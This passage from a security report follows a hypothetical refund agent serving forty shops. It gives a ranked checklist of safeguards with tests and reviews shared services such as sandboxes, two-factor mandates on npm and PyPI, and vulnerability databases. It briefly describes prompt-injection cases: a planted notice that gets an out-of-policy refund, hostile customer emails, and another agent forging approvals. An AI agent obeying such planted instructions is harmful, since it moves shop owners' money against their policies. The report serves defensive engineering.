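People can also complete a checklist without doing the work. Scorecard can detect a file explaining how to report vulnerabilities, for example, but not whether anyone reads the reports. Medicine has unusually good evidence on this problem. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff began to use a safety checklist. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, where surgical checklists were widely adopted, found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference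 that could have been due to chance. Ontario's lower initial death rate left less room for improvement, but hospitals required to adopt a checklist may also use it less carefully.

Checklist items for agents are safer when they describe a result the developer can observe. "Have a refund policy" is easy to tick even if the agent ignores the policy. A better item is "try to refund a 70-day-old order and confirm that no money moves," which the developer can tick only if the safeguard works.

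### A ranked checklist for the refund agent

The following checklist is this report's own, based on the incidents, measurements and experiments described so far. No standards body has endorsed it, and nobody has measured its effect. It assumes that the seller hosts the agent for forty shops and can test it without moving real money, using a test shop and the payment service's test mode.

| Rank | Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Test for one person |
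|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary code checks the date, the amount and earlier refunds | A planted notice gets $180 back for the grinder | Call the refund function directly for an order 70 days old, one above the limit and one already refunded. All three calls must fail. |
| 2 | A daily ceiling pauses refunds and alerts the owner | One successful wording works on 500 orders | With a ceiling of five, request six valid refunds. The sixth must wait, and the alert must arrive. |
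| 3 | Hosting, email, code and payment accounts require a passkey or another second step | An intruder logs in and bypasses the agent's limits | Try each account from a new device with only the password. Every attempt must fail. |
| 4 | Each shop has its own key, with only the permissions the agent needs | A token for one job can also delete data, as at PocketOS | Use a test key to send money to a new account, then to reach a second test shop. Both must fail. |
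| 5 | Code confirms that an order belongs to the sender and the shop | A customer or shop sees somebody else's records | Request another test customer's order, then another shop's. The agent must receive neither. |
| 6 | Live keys stay out of published code and the coding agent's folders | A stranger or a coding agent finds a working key | Plant a fake key in the right format and run the secret scanner. It must find the fake and nothing else. |
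| 7 | One switch stops refunds in every shop | Losses continue while the seller looks for the fault | Queue several refunds and use the switch from a phone. None may go through afterwards. |
| 8 | A second provider holds a backup that the agent can't reach | One command deletes the data and its backups | Restore the backup on an empty machine. Then try to delete it with the agent's credentials, which must fail. |
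| 9 | A daily job compares the agent's log with the payment service's list | A wrongful refund goes unnoticed for weeks | Issue a refund by hand. The next comparison must report it. |
| 10 | Outside tools have fixed versions and run in a container | A malicious add-on or update reads private files | Put a dummy file outside the permitted folder and make the tool request it. The request must fail. |

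The ranking reflects how much money or data the seller could lose in a failure and whether the safeguard still works after the model follows an attacker's instructions. Refund checks and the daily ceiling come first because they control the agent's most harmful action. Secure logins come next because an intruder with access to the seller's hosting account could change the code that enforces those limits. Outside tools come last only because this agent might not use any.

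Other developers would need a different order. A maintainer who publishes an MCP server should start with the publishing account and make read-only access the default. Anyone building a coding agent should put the container first, because running code is the most harmful thing the agent can do. A seller whose product already holds customers' keys should finish the first five items before adding another shop.

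Several tests bypass the model. If the seller tested the date check only by emailing a false management notice, the model might refuse the refund, and the seller wouldn't discover that the check was missing. Calling the refund function directly shows whether the code works. The seller should repeat these tests whenever the code, keys or settings change.

The seller should still send some hostile emails, since the model can mishandle requests in ways that the code permits. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) reports that OWASP offers an application called FinBot for practising attacks on agents. It is meant for cybersecurity teams, but a solo developer could practise there without risking a customer's shop.

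The ten items don't include hardened prompts and filters because testing them against a few known attacks gives little evidence that they will stop a new one. They are still worth adding after the ten items are done.

The person who writes the code also runs these tests and may overlook the same problem both times. An agent could pass all ten while promising customers refunds that the shop will never pay, because none of the tests checks its replies. A shop owner with no security training may notice such a promise by reading twenty test replies before switching the agent on.

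## Shared services and secure defaults

Developers who work through such a checklist all build much the same container, login and log. Eykholt and colleagues argue that securing agents now takes more knowledge than typical developers have, and that researchers should offer "plug-and-play" tools instead of more demands for secure development. Their example is a hardened sandbox that specialists build once and any developer can use through a simple interface.

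Some organisations that sent comments to NIST also called for shared knowledge. According to Wallsten and Lam, Google wanted common benchmarks for agents, while Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a database of AI vulnerabilities modelled on CVE. The Agentic Futures Initiative proposed that industries exchange warnings through their information-sharing centres.

Many services of this kind already exist, and most are cheap or free for a small developer.

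| Service | What it takes over | Who runs it | Usual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted sandbox | Isolating and deleting the machine that runs an agent's code | Companies such as Tensorlake and E2B | By the second, often with free credit |
| Managed sign-in | Login pages, passwords and access tokens | Companies such as Auth0 | Free for a small product's first users |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Issuing and expiring the keys for each release | npm and PyPI, with code hosts such as GitHub | Free for public packages |
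| Restrictive defaults | Choosing the safe setting | Maintainers of frameworks and installers | Free |
| Registry of packages, tools or skills | Removing known malware | GitHub for npm, the Python Software Foundation for PyPI, the MCP and OpenClaw projects for their own | Free |
| Vulnerability database | Collecting reported faults | The CVE programme, with US government money; Google for OSV | Free |
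| Test suite | Writing common attacks and scoring the results | Mostly universities and public AI institutes | Free software, plus the model calls |

### Hosted sandboxes

To use a hosted sandbox, the harness sends the provider a script the model wrote. The provider starts a small isolated machine, runs the script, returns the output and deletes the machine. This fixes weak isolation and leftover storage, two of the faults in the products Eykholt and colleagues tested.

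The developer still decides what goes into the sandbox and what the script can reach. If a developer copies a customer list into the sandbox and leaves internet access on, a hijacked agent can upload the list. Some providers allow internet access by default because agents often download packages.

The price of renting a sandbox is rarely an obstacle. In 2025, E2B charged about five cents an hour per virtual processor and gave new customers $100 of credit. At that rate, a thousand 30-second jobs on two processors would cost less than a dollar in processor time. The container experiments described earlier suggest what a sandbox can block, but they don't show whether small teams that rent one suffer fewer break-ins. The refund seller would use a sandbox mainly for the coding agent.

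A sandbox also doesn't protect developers while they install it. On 8 October 2026, researchers found a malicious version of the software kit that developers install to use Tensorlake, about 11 minutes after it was published. At the kit's average of 12,000 downloads a week, that would have allowed roughly 13 downloads. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the code ran during installation, on the developer's own machine, and searched it for publishing tokens and other secrets. The theft happened outside Tensorlake's isolation, which worked as designed.

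### Defaults in frameworks and installers

The Tensorlake malware relied on an install script, which is code that a package can run on installation. Until 2026, npm ran these scripts unless the user turned them off. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) notes that version 12, released in July, runs them only if the user turns them on. A developer who had upgraded and kept the new default would not have triggered the malware by installing the kit. Malicious code can still run when the developer's program loads the package.

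In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a filing from the Center for a New American Security, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) argue that most users won't adopt a protection that takes manual effort. They want developers to build safe settings into their products, including the points at which an agent must ask for approval. They offer no figures on adoption, but OpenClaw shows how protections can depend on the user. Eykholt and colleagues found that it could run tools in containers, yet in February 2026 its main session ran without a sandbox unless the user set one up. Its permission lists applied at several levels, with complicated rules about which took priority, so a user who tried to tighten them could easily make a mistake.

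Good defaults can also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing its coding agent cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. This is a vendor's own figure, but it is consistent with complaints about approval fatigue. Developers still have to notice when a default doesn't suit their product. For example, a framework can require approval for every payment, but the developer has to add the rule that a particular shop stops giving refunds after 30 days.

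### Managed sign-in and short-lived credentials

A managed sign-in service handles passwords, passkeys and OAuth tokens. Auth0's free plan has allowed up to 25,000 monthly users since 2024, far more than the staff of forty small shops. The refund seller would still have to restrict which programs can register, choose which permissions to request, and check on every call that a token belongs to the right shop.

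Package registries offer short-lived credentials through trusted publishing. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub project and release script may publish a package. When the script runs, GitHub issues a signed token, and npm exchanges it for a credential that expires within minutes. The maintainer no longer has to store a long-lived token that someone could steal. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 of its projects used trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of the year's file uploads.

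### Two-factor authentication on npm and PyPI

Package registries are the best precedent for a shared service that imposes a control on small developers. GitHub, which runs npm, decided to require two-factor authentication for maintainers of popular packages after attackers took over accounts and put malicious code into the packages ua-parser-js, coa and rc (GitHub, 2021). Few developers had adopted it voluntarily. In May 2022, GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* reported that about 16.5% of active GitHub users and 6.44% of npm users used a second factor.

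Requiring two-factor authentication worked much better than making it optional. GitHub required it for selected groups of code contributors in 2023, and nearly 95% of them complied, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). These contributors may have been more willing than the average user, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Support requests about two-factor authentication fell by a third, which GitHub attributes to careful design, such as asking people to check their setup after 28 days, before a mistake could lock them out.

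PyPI went further and required every user to have a second factor starting on 1 January 2024. In IT Brew's *After malicious uploads, PyPi makes multi-factor a must* (2023), a Python Software Foundation official said that individual developers were more vulnerable than business users. By August 2024, more than 140,000 of about 850,000 accounts had a second factor, according to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024). That total understates adoption among active users because many accounts were dormant. About 80% of people who had logged in since January had set up a second factor, and the others couldn't publish anything until they did.

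npm's first two-factor authentication (2FA) mandates left out most small maintainers. They began with the maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents, and GitHub planned to extend them to packages with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents (*Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA*, 2022). Other users who didn't opt in to 2FA received a login code by email, according to npm's *Threats and Mitigations*. An emailed code gives no protection if the maintainer's email domain expires and an attacker registers it. Accounts outside the mandate also put popular packages at risk. Aqua Security's *New npm Flaws Let Attackers Better Target Packages for Account Takeover* estimated that attackers could reach 32% of the top 35 packages through the owners of smaller packages that those packages depend on.

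Neither registry has published takeover counts from before and after its mandate. PyPI says, without giving figures, that the risk fell "drastically", which is plausible for attacks that need only a stolen password.

### How attackers got past the second factor

In July 2025, four PyPI maintainers typed their login codes into a copy of the site at pypj.org. The copy passed each code to the real site before the code expired, which let the attackers log in and upload two malicious versions of the num2words package (Hopper, 2026). A passkey would have stopped this. PyPI began to ask for email confirmation when someone used these weaker codes from a new device, and by the end of 2025 more than 52% of its active users had a second factor that resists phishing.

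On npm, attackers increasingly stole publishing tokens, which let software release a package without a person logging in. The Shai-Hulud worm began with one phished maintainer in September 2025 and spread to more than 500 packages, according to VentureBeat. In August 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a similar worm, ChainDrop, on an even larger scale. Microsoft found that ChainDrop used each stolen token to infect the victim's other packages and could also plant settings files for AI coding tools in the victim's projects.

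Even careful maintainers can lose control of their packages. On 31 March 2026, attackers published malware through the account of the main maintainer of Axios, a library with about 100 million weekly downloads. The malware stayed available for just under three hours, according to UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*. The maintainer said he had two-factor authentication on "practically everything".

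Short-lived credentials have also failed to prevent attacks, even at a large company like Red Hat. In June 2026, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account, added code without review and used Red Hat's own release system to request valid tokens. Unit 42 reported that they published at least 32 infected packages. The tokens soon expired, but the attackers could request new ones.

GitHub has gradually restricted npm tokens that skip two-factor authentication. In May 2026 it cancelled those with write access, and some automated releases failed until maintainers replaced the tokens, according to VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Since the end of July, new tokens of this kind can't change an account's settings. GitHub also plans to stop them from publishing directly in January 2027, so that a maintainer has to approve each release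 prepared with one, according to its *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026).

Developers who publish an MCP server on npm or PyPI get these protections without building anything. They still have to choose a passkey, delete old tokens and protect the GitHub account that controls their releases.

### Registries of tools and skills

Registries can also remove reported malware. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% within four hours and 92% within a day. No solo developer could do this for every package they use. The security company Bloom estimates that AI agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them. Bloom sells security products, so it may have an incentive to overstate the number, but even 35 packages a month would be more than most people would review.

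Many people can install a popular package in four hours, though. A small developer can reduce the risk by setting the installer to ignore versions less than a day or two old, which some installers now allow. A one-day delay would have avoided both the Axios and Tensorlake malware. The delay also applies to urgent security fixes, so the developer needs to be able to override it.

The people who run registries also have limited time, so a shared service can lack overnight cover, as the refund seller does. PyPI had no round-the-clock response team in 2024, and one malware report over the 4 July holiday waited just over four days. Hopper wrote in May 2026 that its safety team was one person.

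Registries for agent tools vary in what they check. The MCP project's official registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, checks that a publisher controls the name they use but leaves scanning the code to others. OpenClaw's marketplace scans uploads for malware. So a listing may confirm who published a tool, or that a scanner found no known malware, but the developer still has to decide what the tool may access.

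### Vulnerability databases and test suites

A shared database spares developers from searching for faults that others have already found. A free tool can compare a project's packages with OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, and report any matches. The developer then has to update or remove the affected packages.

OSV's coverage has serious gaps. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes eight malicious packages from a single operator. Clubic's *MALFEX* reports that three of them were still on npm when researchers last checked. Two of those three had no OSV entry, and the entry for the third covered only two of its four malicious versions. One of the two without an entry, function-flag, accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads (92%), and a scanner that relied only on OSV would have missed it.

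A database for agents would be harder to run. CVE and OSV can already describe ordinary programming mistakes in MCP servers. But if a particular wording causes a model to misbehave, there may be no line of code to fix, and Hayum and colleagues point out that developers can't easily confirm that retraining solved the problem. Publishing the exact wording would also help attackers. Hayum and colleagues propose that NIST's AI centre help build a shared list of unusual agent behaviour, with agreed warning signs and alert thresholds. A hosting company could then watch for those signs for its customers. Google and Microsoft already sell monitoring for agents on their own platforms, though someone still has to respond to the alerts.

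*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), a filing from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a national team to handle agent incidents. Developers above a certain capability or scale would have to report to the team, because companies have reasons to keep failures quiet. A small developer could benefit from the team's warnings and might be exempt from reporting, depending on the threshold.

Common test suites are most useful when a developer is choosing a model or a defence. Anyone can run AgentDojo for the price of the model calls. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) includes security evaluations that buyers could use to compare products, which would save small developers the cost of running them. But tests that use fixed attacks greatly overstate how well some defences work, and no public suite tests an agent against a particular shop's returns policy. The Princeton researchers who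 responded to NIST also asked for reliability tests, and argued that critical infrastructure needs at least 99.9% reliability. At that rate, a refund agent answering 1,000 emails a day would still get about one wrong every day.

### Who pays

Free services often depend on a few sponsors for money. Microsoft owns GitHub, which runs npm. Amazon Web Services and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, paid for PyPI's first safety engineer and its malware reporting project. The Open Technology Fund, which relies on US government money, paid for PyPI's first security audit in 2023.

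Some funds support individual projects directly. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for security work on open-source software that many others depend on. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund has given selected projects $10,000 each along with security training. Volunteers have to apply and be chosen, so these funds help maintainers of well-known projects more than developers who have just published their first MCP server.

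Public money can also come with conditions. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) invests in the security of open-source software, including agent protocols. In October 2025, the Python Software Foundation withdrew from a $1.5 million grant under one of the NSF's earlier security programmes because the terms restricted diversity work across the whole organisation. The money would have helped PyPI review uploads automatically.

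Securing shared components is the best use of a small budget. Suppose an audit costs $50,000. Most solo developers can't afford that, but if the audited MCP server has 50,000 users, it comes to $1 per user. A fund for these audits would also need to pay for fixing the faults they find and for another audit after major changes.

### Dependence on large providers

A small developer who moves to a shared service has little influence over it. For example, npm's trusted publishing identified a maintainer's GitHub project by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives every project. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the project, a stranger could often claim the old name and publish the package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that Bloom told GitHub about the flaw in June and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October,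 though Bloom says its last six follow-up messages went unanswered. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. Maintainers couldn't fix it themselves, but they can check their list of trusted projects and remove any they no longer control.

Relying on a shared provider can make each developer safer but also make the worst failures larger. If 1,000 developers each built their own login, with a 5% chance of a serious break-in every year, about 50 would suffer one in a typical year. If they all used one provider with a 0.5% chance, the average would fall to five a year, but only because most years would have no break-ins and about one year in 200 would have a break-in that affected all 1,000 at once.

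The refund seller can prepare for that year by keeping some limits outside the provider's control. If a thief got through the sign-in service, the payment service's daily limit would still apply. Standard methods such as OAuth and ordinary containers make it easier to leave a provider that fails or raises its prices. The seller can also keep all calls to a sandbox in one part of the code, so that it is easier to switch to another provider's sandbox.

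Large platforms could also become gatekeepers. Hayum and colleagues want agents to carry signed proof of who built them and which model they use. A model company or cloud host could sign for agents running on its own systems, but an agent on a maintainer's own computer might have nobody to sign for it. Hayum and colleagues suggest that requiring a trusted intermediary could be "a feature, not a bug", but other companies could then refuse a volunteer's agent access to their services, however secure it is.

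Websites faced a similar problem, because browsers trust only certificates from approved issuers. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, has issued free certificates since 2015, so a personal site can now meet the same requirement as a bank's. Agent identity would need a similar source of free credentials. PyPI has also reduced its dependence on GitHub by accepting releases from GitLab, including GitLab servers that organisations run themselves.

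### False assurance from a badge

Trusted publishing usually leaves a provenance record, a signed statement of which project and script built a package. A valid record proves where a package came from but doesn't make it safe, because an attacker who controls that source can sign malware. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a compromised package whose provenance was valid. A release made through the flaw that Bloom found would also have carried a valid record.

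Provenance records are still useful. The genuine Axios release had one and the malicious release didn't, so a tool that compared them would have detected the difference. npm accepted the malicious release because checking provenance was optional. A missing record is a weaker warning sign for a new or unfamiliar package, since only 17% of PyPI uploads in 2025 included one.

Certificates for agents could mislead people in the same way. Mallah warns that certifying agents one at a time creates a false sense of security, because harm can arise from how agents interact. A certified refund agent could still pay out wrongly if another shop's agent wrote a forged approval into records the refund agent relies on. A certificate is more useful if it lists the exact test and its date.

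### What remains for the refund seller

Suppose the seller adopts every suitable service. The table shows what each would leave undone.

| Duty | What a service can do | What the seller still does |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rules | The payment service blocks refunds larger than the original payment | Writes the date check and the shop's own limits |
| Daily ceiling | The payment service enforces a cap, if it offers one | Sets the cap, or builds it, and decides who gets the alert |
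| Shop logins | A sign-in service checks passwords and passkeys | Chooses permissions and removes shops that leave |
| Payment keys | A secret store encrypts and replaces them | Makes sure that one shop's request can't use another's key |
| Customer records | The database host encrypts them | Confirms that an order belongs to the person asking |
| Outside tools | A registry removes known malware, and a sandbox contains the rest | Picks the tools and limits what they can reach |
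| Logs and backups | A host stores copies that the agent can't change | Reads the alerts and practises restoring the data |
| Testing | A public suite supplies common attacks | Adds tests for the shop's own policy |
| Incidents | Each provider reports its own failures | Stops the agent, tells the shops and meets any legal deadline |

The services remove much of the specialist work, such as isolating machines and storing passwords. They don't supply the rules about whose money may move and why, because only the seller and the shops know them. If the seller bought everything in the table but left out the date check, the agent would still pay the $180 grinder refund, using a properly issued credential and recording the payment in a log that nobody could alter.
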